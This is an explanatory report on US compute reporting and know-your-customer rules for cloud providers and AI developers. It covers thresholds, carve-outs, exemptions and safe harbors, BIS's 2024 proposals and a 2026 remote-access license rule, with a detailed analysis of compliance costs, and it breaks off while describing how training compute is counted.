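# Exemptions, thresholds and safe harbors in compute reporting rules

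## What compute reporting rules require and whom they burden

Compute reporting rules are laws that require firms owning or renting out large amounts of computing power to tell a government who uses it, or how much. "Compute" is shorthand for processing capacity, much of it now in the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Governments took an interest for two partly overlapping reasons. First, hackers rent servers under false names, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive. Second, training a leading AI model requires thousands of chips for weeks, so chip use is one of the few ways an outsider might notice the work.

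Most customers of a cloud company do neither of these things. They host online shops, run payrolls and store photographs. Treating them all as suspects costs money and yields little, so regulators have looked for ways to spare them. Most of the detailed drafting comes from the United States, particularly from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Much of what BIS drafted between 2021 and 2026 never took effect.

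### From the data center to the customer

The owner of a data center is at the bottom of the supply chain, providing the building, power and cooling and often renting floor space to other firms. The owner knows its tenants' names and how much electricity they use, but usually knows little about what their machines are doing.

A cloud provider owns or leases chips and rents them out. The rental at issue here is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which gives customers processing, storage or networking on which they can run their own software. Most of the American vocabulary comes from a rule proposed in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It defines IaaS broadly, including free trials, virtual servers that share one machine, and "bare-metal" servers reserved for a single customer. The definition also covers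 some services that a layperson would not think of as renting a computer, such as content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers.

The provider can see the customer's account, payments and login IP addresses, and how many chips the customer holds and for how long. It does not ordinarily inspect the customer's software, and on a bare-metal server it may learn little more than that the machine is busy. It also may not know who the customer is. When the Commerce Department asked in 2021 what data providers collect before opening an account, commenters said this was not uniform, though providers normally ask for an email address and a means of payment.

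A reseller may buy computing capacity from a provider and sell it to customers. The provider then sees one large account, and only the reseller can know who the customers are, if it has asked. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited foreign resellers as one reason for its proposal, because they might not track customers' identities at all, leaving American investigators with nobody to serve a legal demand on. The provider can count the chips but often doesn't know who is using them, and neither the provider nor the reseller can be sure of the purpose.

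A company can have several roles in the supply chain, and the legal consequences depend on the role. Under the January 2024 proposal, a US reseller counts as a US provider, but a foreign subsidiary of a US provider does not. The rule would affect a foreign reseller only through its US supplier, which would have to drop the reseller as a customer unless the reseller also checked identities.

### Identifying, reporting and licensing

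Discussions of these rules tend to conflate three duties. One is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires a provider to establish who a customer is before or while serving it. Banks have had such duties for decades. The provider keeps the results on file and does not have to tell the government about any particular customer unless the government asks.

A reporting duty requires someone to send information to the government without being asked. It applies when someone has trained a model above a certain size or owns a cluster, which is a large group of chips networked to work as one. The provider may have to report on its customer, or the developer or owner may have to report on itself.

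A license duty forbids a transaction until the government permits it. It matters for reporting because, in practice, a firm must do most of the work that the other duties require just to find out whether it needs a license. The clearest case is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the only instrument discussed here that now binds data centers directly. It requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so knows that a data center will use them to provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

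To apply that test, a data center has to trace each customer's ownership to the ultimate parent and add up the capacity it provides to the companies of concern. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer it from a firm's willful avoidance of the facts. In a January 2026 chip-license rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already required applicants to show that the chips' recipient would run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, and to list remote users with ties to eight named countries or territories, including China and Russia. Under guidance from mid-2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarizes, exporters had to establish where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters as well as where the customer is located.

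### The American instruments and where they stand

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Two of its provisions shaped the later rules. First, the rules had to reflect the type of account, how customers open it and what providers already know about them, so as to identify malicious foreign users "while also avoiding an undue burden" on providers. Second, the Secretary could exempt any provider, type of account or customer, including on a finding that it followed good security practice. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice published in September 2021, requested views before any rule text existed. It drew 21 comments, and Commerce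 published a draft rule more than two years later.

By then, policymakers were concerned about AI as well as hacking. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, directed Commerce to propose rules requiring providers to report foreign customers' large training runs and to make their foreign resellers check identities. It also directed Commerce to collect information from companies developing the most capable models and from owners of large clusters. BIS then issued two proposals. The first, dated January 29, 2024, covered both the identity checks called for by the 2021 order and the reports on foreign customers' training runs.

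The other proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024, and would require developers and cluster owners to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the following six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the thresholds as training runs of more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry for the national defense. BIS had already used that power once, on January 26, 2024, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The United States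 has therefore had one round of compute reporting, although none of these rules is final.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and left his own 2021 order in place. The 2021 order still supports the identity checks in the January 2024 proposal, but no presidential order now supports that proposal's reports on AI training or its duties toward foreign resellers. The September 2024 proposal lost its mandate entirely, although the Defense Production Act would still allow BIS to ask the same questions.

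Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by December 2026, and neither appears to have been formally withdrawn, but the evidence is thinner than one would like. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in a public database of AI law, lists the January text as proposed; the entry draws on a copy from March 2025. For the September text there is something odder. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced highlights of the agency's rulemaking agenda in September 2025, and there the reporting rule still stood under "Final Rule Stage", months after the order behind it had gone. That may reflect a live plan or simply an entry nobody had removed. The January proposal was not on the list at all. (A rule on "Cloud Computing Products and Services" was, but it belongs to a separate program on technology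 supply chains.)

A summary of the following year's agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists neither proposal as pending, completed or withdrawn. But the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the proposals' absence proves little. A firmer answer would require checking the full agenda, which Commerce announced on August 14, 2026, in the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026). "Proposed and dormant" is probably the fairest description of both proposals, and no provider has to comply with either.

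The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote-access rule on November 15, 2026, and it took effect on publication four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may still amend the text. Its stated purpose, according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around limits on shipping chips by renting the same chips in a third country. Data centers that were already providing significant compute to the companies of concern have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

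The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that BIS said four months later it would not enforce. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS also makes contestable claims in the new rule about the legality of earlier arrangements. Some operators may therefore have to argue about whether their past arrangements were legal, as well as their future ones.

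Congress has been working on the same gap. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the export-control statute to remote use of controlled technology. BIS has addressed such use less directly, by requiring licenses for the movement of chips and for later changes in how a data center uses them. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Any later action is unconfirmed, so a drafter should check the Senate's record before assuming that the bill has or has not become law.

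### The identity checks of the January 2024 proposal

Even if it is dormant, the January 2024 text is still the most complete US draft of a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for cloud companies, and most arguments about whom to exempt refer to it. It would mainly require each provider to have a Customer Identification Program (CIP), which consists of written procedures for collecting, verifying and storing customers' identity information.

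From a foreign customer the provider would have to obtain, at a minimum:

- a name and address, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- the means and source of payment, down to a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who control it or hold at least a quarter of it. The provider would need the same details for any beneficial owner who is foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identification numbers because it thought they were unnecessary and unduly burdensome to verify.

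The provider must then verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It may use documents, other methods or both, as long as it can form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It must also decide in advance when a failed check means refusing an account, allowing restricted use while it keeps trying, or closing the account, and how a legitimate customer can correct a mistake. It must keep records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Each year, the provider must certify to Commerce that it has reviewed the program, updated it for new services and threats, and kept count of the customers it could not verify. The accompanying form requires much more information, including the number of customers and staff, the tools the provider uses to detect abuse, and a list of every foreign reseller. A new provider would have to file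 before serving its first foreign customer.

The BIS preamble and the rule text differ on whether providers must collect the minimum data from American customers. The preamble describes collecting it from all prospective customers and verifying only the foreign ones. The rule text requires it only for foreign customers, and exempts an account from the rules once the provider has determined that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. On either reading, an American with a small website gets some version of the questions, because the provider can only determine a customer's status by asking and must exercise "reasonable due diligence" toward anyone who claims to be American. The definition of IaaS also includes trial offerings, so a foreign student who tries a free server for an afternoon is subject to the same minimum data requirements as a foreign bank.

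BIS expected to give providers about a year to comply after it issued a final rule. Violators could face civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute that authorizes most US sanctions.

### Five ways to narrow a duty

Drafters can narrow duties like these in several ways, but the names for them are easy to confuse. To see the differences, suppose the law requires a fictional provider, Northline Cloud, to verify every foreign customer and report each one that uses a large amount of compute.

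A threshold is an amount of computing work or capacity below which a duty does not apply. If reporting starts at a thousand chips, Northline has nothing to report about a customer in Nairobi who rents eight. Northline doesn't need to apply for this or get approval, but it does have to count the chips each customer rents.

A carve-out is a category of customer, provider or use that the text of the rule exempts from the duty, regardless of size. Suppose a retailer in São Paulo rents two thousand of Northline's chips to recommend products to shoppers, and the law exempts such recommender systems. Northline owes no report, even though the retailer is far above the threshold. The November 2026 license rule contains this carve-out, on the reasoning that product and content recommendations do not pose the same national security threat. To apply it, Northline needs to know what the chips are being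 used for, which is what a provider can see least well.

A company seeking an exemption must comply with the duty until an agency lifts it. For example, Northline might send Commerce a description of how it detects and shuts down abusive accounts, and Commerce might release it from the identity checks in return. The January 2024 proposal offered roughly this arrangement.

A safe harbor is conduct, defined in advance, that counts as compliance or protects a firm from penalties. For example, the law might provide that comparing a passport with a live photograph is sufficient to verify a customer's identity. If Northline does this and still opens an account for someone with an excellent forgery, the government cannot fine it for the error. Northline still had to do the check, so a safe harbor removes legal uncertainty but may save a firm very little work.

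Reliance means one firm may count another firm's identity checks as its own. Some of Northline's customers come through a reseller in Lisbon that has already checked their identity documents, so Northline does not have to ask for them again. The law has to specify which firm is responsible if the reseller was careless.

Officials do not always distinguish these terms. In 2024, BIS asked whether there were "safe harbor activities" that might form the basis of an exemption program, which confuses a safe harbor, a standard a firm can meet by itself, with an exemption, which it has to request. A de minimis rule ordinarily disregards amounts too small to matter, but in export control it refers to the share of US content in a foreign-made item. Firms cannot use it to escape the license duty in the November 2026 rule. That rule still has a compute threshold, so a lawyer who reports that it has "no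 de minimis level" does not mean that it applies to a single chip.

### Leaving out those who matter, catching those who do not

An exemption, threshold or safe harbor can fail by leaving out people the rule is meant to find, or by covering people it doesn't need to find. Who belongs in each group depends on the rule's purpose, a point that many loose arguments about "sparing small customers" get wrong.

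Suppose that Northline has 10,000 foreign accounts, 100 of which exceed a compute threshold. If the purpose is to find large training runs, and five customers are carrying them out, all five will be among the 100. Checking only those 100 reduces the number of needless checks from 9,995 to 95 and misses nobody. If the purpose is instead to find 20 hackers, 19 of whom rent only a cheap server for a weekend, the same threshold misses those 19, and 99 of the 100 checks fall on innocent customers. These figures are invented, but the pattern follows from how much compute each group needs. The hackers that the Bureau of Industry and Security described in 2024 depend on temporary accounts that they can quickly replace, which doesn't require much compute.

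The January 2024 proposal served both purposes, which partly explains why critics attacked it from opposite sides. Some commenters on the 2021 notice opposed any exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. Others thought identity checks would be futile because serious attackers know how to get past them, leaving almost all of the burden on harmless users. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology-policy think tank, accepted the goal but called the proposed means ineffective. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure firms, objected on behalf of "a wide range of companies in the Internet ecosystem" and users who value their privacy.

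These are mostly the views of companies that would have had to pay, or of groups close to them, and they are predictions about an untested rule. One of them identifies a way the two errors can make each other worse. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud arm, argued that the checks could push customers toward foreign providers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). A customer who leaves may be harmless and only want to avoid the paperwork, but a hacker can also leave and would then be beyond the reach of the American rule.

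## How to estimate the cost of a reporting rule

An exemption saves at most what compliance would have cost, so a drafter needs to estimate that cost before deciding whom to exempt. US agencies normally produce several estimates. An executive order on rulemaking requires a regulatory impact analysis, which compares a rule's costs and benefits in dollars. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to consider small businesses separately, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to estimate how many hours people will spend collecting and reporting information.

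BIS did all of this for the identity checks it proposed in January 2024. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists every wage, hour and headcount, so anyone can redo the calculation. BIS put the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The top of that range is more than 600 times the bottom, so the range is nearly useless as a forecast. The individual cost items are more useful because they show which costs a given exemption would remove.

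### Counting the firms

For its lower bound, BIS identified a core group of about 25 cloud providers operating in the United States. It assumed that they sell everything directly to customers, with no domestic resellers.

For its upper bound, BIS added the 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, for a total of 1,837. Telecommunications resellers buy capacity on telephone and data networks and sell it on. BIS wrote that most of them probably do not resell cloud services, but that all of them possibly could. About 99 percent of the resellers, or 1,791 firms, have 500 or fewer employees. The upper bound therefore consists almost entirely of small businesses, although BIS had no data on how many of them sell cloud computing.

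The upper bound may also be too low. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, pointed to another Census category whose description is much closer to what the proposal regulates. It covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, and had over 17,000 entities in 2021. BIS seems to have come to agree. Its September 2024 proposal called the code for the same family of businesses "the most apt", though BIS was deciding which firms count as small, not estimating how many firms to expect. Many data-processing companies don't rent out servers, so 17,000 is also an upper bound, though a better-chosen one.

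### Pricing the tasks

To estimate the cost of each task, BIS multiplied the number of firms by the share likely to do it, the hours needed and an hourly wage. It took average wages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and doubled them to cover benefits and overhead. That gave $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer.

Learning about the rule takes ten hours of a lawyer's time and two of a manager's, which costs $1,806 per firm. BIS assumed that half of the firms would do this in the low case, because many already collect similar information, and 90 percent in the high case. Developing a Customer Identification Program (CIP) takes a manager 80 hours, which costs $9,440. In the low case, a fifth of the firms have already developed one.

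The firm then has yearly costs. Collecting and verifying one customer's details takes 20 minutes and costs about $39. BIS assumed that each firm opens 100 new accounts subject to the rule per year in the low case and 1,000 in the high case. Updating the program costs $4,872 if the firm does it once a year with 20 hours of a manager's time and 16 of a lawyer's. In the high case, the firm makes three updates a year, two of them because its business or the threats have changed. Each takes 80 hours of a manager's time and 24 of a lawyer's, for a total of $39,624 a year. The annual certification to the Commerce Department costs another $1,729 to $3,617.

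Some firms also have foreign resellers. Explaining the rule to them and helping them set up a program would take a manager three weeks and a lawyer ten hours, at a cost of $15,730. Processing the resellers' paperwork, and reporting on foreign customers who train large AI models, would cost $4,084 to $11,000 a year. BIS did not know how many US providers have foreign resellers, since the providers treat this as confidential. It guessed about half, with a quarter as the lower bound and three quarters as the upper.

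| Task | Per firm, low | Per firm, high | All firms per year, low | All firms per year, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule (once) | $1,806 | $1,806 | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing a CIP (once) | $9,440 | $9,440 | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new accounts (yearly) | $3,894 | $38,940 | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP (yearly) | $4,872 | $39,624 | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
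| Certifying (yearly) | $1,729 | $3,617 | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers (once) | $15,730 | $15,730 | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports (yearly) | $4,084 | $11,000 | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | | | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The two right-hand columns spread one-time costs over ten years at an interest rate of 7 percent, so $9,440 becomes $1,256 a year. BIS repeated the calculation at 3 percent and got totals of $270,672 and about $170.9 million. The low end of its headline range comes from the 3 percent calculation and the high end from the 7 percent one.

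Most of the gap between the low and high totals comes from uncertainty about who is covered. Raising only the number of firms and the shares doing each task to their high values increases the low total from $276,633 to about $30.5 million. Raising only the accounts, updates and hours increases it to about $1.75 million. A regulator could therefore have improved the estimate more by surveying how many resellers sell cloud services than by studying more closely how long an identity check takes. If one in ten telecommunications resellers sold cloud services, the high total would fall to roughly $19 million.

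### A small reseller's bill

A single firm's costs are easier to interpret. Birchfield Hosting, for example, is a fictional American company with eight employees and $500,000 in annual revenue. It rents servers from a large provider and resells them to small businesses. It opens 100 new accounts a year for foreign customers. As a US reseller, it has the same duties as the large provider. It has no foreign resellers of its own, and none of its customers train large AI models.

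On the low assumptions, Birchfield spends 92 hours learning the rule and writing its program, which costs $11,246. Each year after that, it spends 33 hours checking customers, 36 hours updating the program and 13 hours on the certification. The annual total is 82 hours and $10,495, or about 2 percent of revenue.

Under the high assumptions, the start-up cost is the same because BIS used one set of hours for both cases. The yearly work rises to 671 hours, a third of a full-time job, and the yearly cost rises to $82,181, or 16 percent of revenue. In the high case, Birchfield has ten times as many new foreign customers, and each update is longer and more frequent. These changes need not occur together, so the next table separates them.

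| New foreign accounts per year | Short yearly update and certification | Three long updates and a long certification |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,495 ($105 per account) | $47,135 ($471 per account) |
| 1,000 | $45,541 ($46 per account) | $82,181 ($82 per account) |

Birchfield's yearly bill is a fixed sum plus about $39 to check each new account. The fixed sum is $6,601 with the short update (left-hand column) and $43,241 with the long updates (right-hand column). At 100 new accounts a year, the fixed sum is 63 percent of the bill in the first case and 92 percent in the second. The checks cost more than the fixed sum only if Birchfield opens more than about 170 accounts a year with the short update, or about 1,110 with the long ones.

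This affects the choice of exemption. Suppose a rule excused 90 of Birchfield's 100 new customers from identity checks because they rent very little. Birchfield would save about $3,500 a year but still pay about $7,000, because it would have to maintain, update and certify a program for the remaining ten. Excusing Birchfield itself would save both amounts. An exemption for small customers mainly helps firms that have many of them, and those firms are usually large.

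If Birchfield took on one foreign reseller, its start-up cost would more than double, to $26,976, and its yearly cost would go up by another $4,084 to $11,000. BIS used the same figures for a firm with one foreign reseller as for one with fifty, so a small provider might reasonably decide that a single foreign reseller isn't worth having.

### Problems inside the estimate

Some of BIS's assumptions look wrong even without outside evidence. In the low case, 20 firms each open 100 new accounts subject to the rule. That is 2,000 new foreign accounts a year for the whole American cloud industry, including the four companies that BIS said dominate the market. The high case assumes 1.8 million across all firms, which is more plausible in total, but it still assumes that the largest provider opens the same 1,000 accounts as a small telephone reseller.

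BIS also counted only foreign customers, although a provider has to establish somehow that the others are American. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers would end up verifying everyone, since a wrong guess could cost up to $250,000 per violation. If Birchfield opened 900 American accounts alongside its 100 foreign ones, and each took the same 20 minutes, its checking costs, the only ones that grow with the number of customers, would be $38,940 instead of $3,894. BIS did not intend this, and a simple question on the sign-up page might be enough for most Americans, but the proposal doesn't make clear what is enough.

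The updating costs also seem inconsistent with the start-up costs. BIS assumed that writing the program takes 80 hours of a manager's time and none of a lawyer's. In the high case, the firm updates the program three times a year, and each update takes the same 80 hours plus 24 from a lawyer. Each revision therefore costs 40 percent more than creating the program. Either the start-up figure is too low or the high updating figure is too high. Updating makes up 42 percent of the high total, so correcting the inconsistency could change the headline estimate by tens of millions of dollars.

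The paperwork estimate doesn't fit the cost tables very well either. BIS took midpoints of its low and high cases and estimated that firms would spend 245,229 hours learning the rule, developing a program and implementing it. After that, it expected 84,494 hours a year for updates and certifications. The initial figure includes about 168,500 hours for checking new customers, but the annual figure includes none, even though firms do these checks every year. The annual figure also covers one update a year, while the high-case cost table has three. Working with foreign resellers and reporting on customers adds another 127,328 hours.

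BIS's estimate of the cost to the government contains a simpler mistake. BIS put the cost at $409,200, and explained it as 500 notifications, each taking two employees an average of ten hours at $102.30 an hour. Those numbers multiply to $1,023,000. The amounts are small compared with the costs to industry, but the mismatch suggests that nobody checked the tables very carefully.

### Costs with no line in the tables

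The only costs in the analysis are the time of operations managers and lawyers. The doubled wage used to value that time may cover ordinary office software, but there is no separate line for an identity-checking service, engineers' time, secure storage or lost customers.

According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, most of the money would go to these omitted items. Many providers collect only the information they need to send an invoice when a customer signs up. To examine identity documents and compare them with live photographs, a provider would have to hire an outside vendor and rebuild its sign-up process around the vendor's software. It would then have to store the results securely for years after the customer left. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

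That is about a hundred times BIS's $9,440. But the estimate comes from one unnamed company, in a filing that asks the government to withdraw the rule, and a firm like Birchfield would presumably buy a finished product rather than spend twice its annual revenue building one. The proposal also lets providers choose non-documentary methods, so the photographs may be unnecessary. Still, zero is clearly too low for engineering. Even a tenth of the member's figure would be almost nine times what BIS allowed Birchfield for learning the rule and writing its program.

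A provider has to identify the beneficial owners of each business customer, and the coalition reported that providers rarely if ever ask about them now. The information often isn't public, and customers may not want to give it. Customers would also have to report later changes in ownership, and the provider would have to verify them. BIS estimated the same 20 minutes for a sole trader and a multinational, and did not account for rechecking after the account is open.

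BIS also did not estimate the cost of delay. A provider must verify the customer before opening the account, and cloud customers are used to having a server within minutes. Staff may need only 20 minutes for the check, but a customer who signs up on a Friday evening could wait until Monday for someone to do it. BIS did not estimate the lost business that Amazon Web Services and others predicted, either. That loss would be hard to estimate well because it depends on how many foreign customers would accept the questions and on whether other countries adopt similar rules, and the commenters offered no figures of their own.

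Other errors make the estimate too high. BIS assumed that an operations manager at $118 an hour would check every customer, which a clerk or an automated service could probably do for less. It also assumed that every firm would develop, run and update its own program, even though the proposal would let a provider adopt another provider's program or apply for an exemption. BIS therefore did not estimate what either option would save.

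BIS's figures put a rough limit on what Birchfield could save by adopting its supplier's program. If adopting it were free, Birchfield would save the $9,440 cost of writing its own. If the supplier also handled the updates, Birchfield would save another $4,872 a year on the low assumptions. It would still pay about $5,600 a year to check its customers and certify. Even a rough limit can't be calculated for an exemption, because BIS never estimated the cost of applying for one or of running the security program that would justify it. In the same notice, BIS still described the exemption as a way for providers to reduce their burden, and left them to work out which route was cheaper.

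BIS put no dollar value on the benefits because it could not calculate how many attacks use American cloud services, though it called their potential costs "undoubtedly high". On the high estimate of the rule's cost, it would break even if it prevented about $172 million in harm a year. A few serious attacks could cost that much, but this matters only if the checks would stop some of them. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes at length, concluded in September 2023 that the checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. The low estimate of about $270,000 is hard to believe, but if it were right, a small benefit could still justify the rule.

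### The industry's figures

Commenters who argued that BIS's estimates were too low mostly cited what banks spend on know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software. The banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, which took 31 to 210 days. At those rates, Birchfield would spend between $50,000 and $450,000 a year to check its 100 new customers, compared with $3,894 under BIS's estimates.

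The survey probably covers investigations of large corporate clients rather than routine customer checks. Nearly all of the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees working on KYC, and most handled between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. A bank in the middle of both ranges completes fewer than two reviews per employee per month, which is far too slow for opening ordinary accounts. The survey's figures may be a fair guide to the cost of tracing a multinational's owners, but they are a poor guide to the cost of checking a student who wants a small server.

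The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), whose nearly 400 members include cloud companies, produced the only other estimate for the whole industry. It started from a figure of $25 billion for US banks' spending on KYC compliance in 2019, about 5.2 percent of their revenue. It applied the same percentage to the US cloud infrastructure industry's revenue of $48.6 billion and got $2.5 billion a year, almost 15 times BIS's high total.

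For a small firm, though, the two estimates are similar. At 5.2 percent of revenue, Birchfield would pay $26,000 a year, well within BIS's range of $10,495 to $82,181. The estimates differ mainly for the largest providers. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $520 million a year by SIIA's method but less than $100,000 on BIS's high assumptions.

Neither figure is believable for a company of that size. BIS's is too low because it stops counting at 1,000 new accounts. SIIA's is probably too high, because the cost of writing a program and building software doesn't grow in proportion to sales. Banks' costs are also weak evidence of cloud companies' costs, because banks have to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, which cloud companies would not have to do under this proposal. SIIA itself points to a difference between the two systems a page earlier, where it argues that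 identity checks on cloud customers would be easy to evade without the legal framework that surrounds banking.

SIIA's objection was stronger for the reports on AI training. BIS allowed an average of 20 minutes for each report. But the report would cover a customer's training and cybersecurity practices, and SIIA wrote that providers normally see only how much capacity a customer is using and what kind. They would have to ask customers for the rest, which customers regard as highly confidential and which existing contracts don't oblige them to provide. Renegotiating even one of those contracts would take a lawyer much longer than 20 minutes. However, BIS also allowed 20 to 40 hours of legal advice a year for firms with foreign resellers or reportable customers, which might cover a few such negotiations.

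Both trade groups also warned that money spent on identity checks would come out of the budgets for detecting attacks, but they gave no figures. The warning is most plausible for a company like Birchfield, where the same person probably does both jobs.

### A rule for fifteen companies

The estimated burden was far smaller for the September 2024 proposal, on large AI models and computing clusters, than for the January proposal. The September notice in the Federal Register gives 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, while the January proposal's three paperwork figures add up to about 457,000 hours. BIS believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds proposed in September at the time.

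The September proposal costs less in total almost entirely because it covers so few firms. If 15 companies share 5,000 hours, each spends 333 hours a year. That is four times what Birchfield would spend under the January proposal on the low assumptions and half of what it would spend on the high ones, so each covered company may well do more work than a small reseller would have done under that proposal. At the wages BIS used in January, those hours would cost each company about $39,000 to $52,000 a year, which is trivial for a firm that can afford to train a leading AI model.

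BIS did not explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours, and the number is hard to test. Companies above a threshold would send a short notification each quarter. BIS would send them questions, which they would have 30 days to answer, with 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven to clarify one. The questions would cover physical security and cybersecurity, ownership of the trained model and the results of safety tests, but BIS could add other topics. The burden would therefore depend mostly on questions BIS had not yet written. BIS planned to collect the answers under an existing approval for surveys of defense-related industries and saw no need to revise the cost estimate for that program.

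The estimate also seems to leave out companies that turn out to be below the threshold. A firm that might be close to it has to count both the computing it has done and the computing it plans for the next six months to find out. For most firms the answer is obvious. For perhaps a few dozen it would take some effort, though less if the threshold closely matches something they already measure.

Because so few companies were above the threshold, BIS could skip the small-business analysis required by the Regulatory Flexibility Act. The Act allows this if the agency certifies that the rule won't have much effect on a "substantial number" of small businesses and organizations. The Commerce Department's chief counsel for regulation certified this on the grounds that all of the affected companies were well-resourced technology firms, and that small organizations don't typically have access to so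 much computing power.

This is probably right, but it depends on what "small" means. BIS described a small business as one with at most $47 million in annual revenue and at most 1,500 employees, with lower limits in some industries. Neither limit counts money raised from investors. An AI start-up with 50 employees, a billion dollars in investment and no product yet could therefore train a model large enough to cross a compute threshold and still qualify for a small-business exemption. A handful of such companies wouldn't amount to a "substantial number", though, and they could easily afford the reports.

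The count will also go out of date. BIS wrote that all or virtually all models in use in 2024 fell below the model threshold, and that it expected the number of covered companies to grow. It relied on future updates to the thresholds to limit that growth. Anyone who revives the proposal would need a new count, and perhaps a new certification.

### The license rule now in force

The cost of the November 2026 license rule is harder to tabulate because paperwork is the smallest part of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a standing estimate of 29.7 minutes for its license application form, given in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), an export rule on another subject from the same month. At the wage BIS used in 2024 for an operations manager, that is about $58.

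Half an hour may be enough to fill in the form, but not to trace customers' ownership to find out whether a data center needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks for "robust due diligence" from data centers, foreign chip foundries and exporters. A data center has to check even customers who turn out to have no link to the countries of concern, and the time it spends on them won't appear in any application.

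Estimates based on the 2024 figures vary widely. For a data center with 200 corporate customers, the first round of checks would cost about $7,800 if each took 20 minutes, as BIS assumed for cloud accounts, or between $100,000 and $900,000 if each cost as much as the bank reviews in the Fenergo survey. Banks are a somewhat better comparison here than they were for small cloud accounts, since tracing a company to its ultimate parent is closer to what their compliance staff do. Even so, most customers will have an obvious parent in an obvious country, and only the minority with layers of holding companies will be expensive to check.

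Compliance work continues after the chips arrive. A data center needs a license if it later begins to provide significant computing power to companies of concern, so it has to track who owns its customers and how they use its computing power. The rule also newly requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to US-headquartered companies there can avoid this requirement only if the exporter reports them.

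Some operators may also have engineering costs. The rule can combine the computing power a customer group uses at several linked sites, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to companies of concern from the rest. This could mean moving customers between buildings or leaving some chips idle. An estimate of staff hours, like the one BIS made in 2024, would leave out both costs.

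## Choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold

The September 2024 proposal would have cost industry little because almost no company was above its thresholds. A drafter who wants the same result has to decide what quantity to measure and how much of it triggers the duty to report. The choice of quantity deserves more thought than it usually gets, because it determines who can tell that a customer has crossed the threshold and what they must learn about the customer to do so.

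### Four quantities a rule can count

One option is the total number of operations (single arithmetic steps) in a training run. A developer can estimate this before the run by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses (values adjusted during training) by the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on, then by six. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

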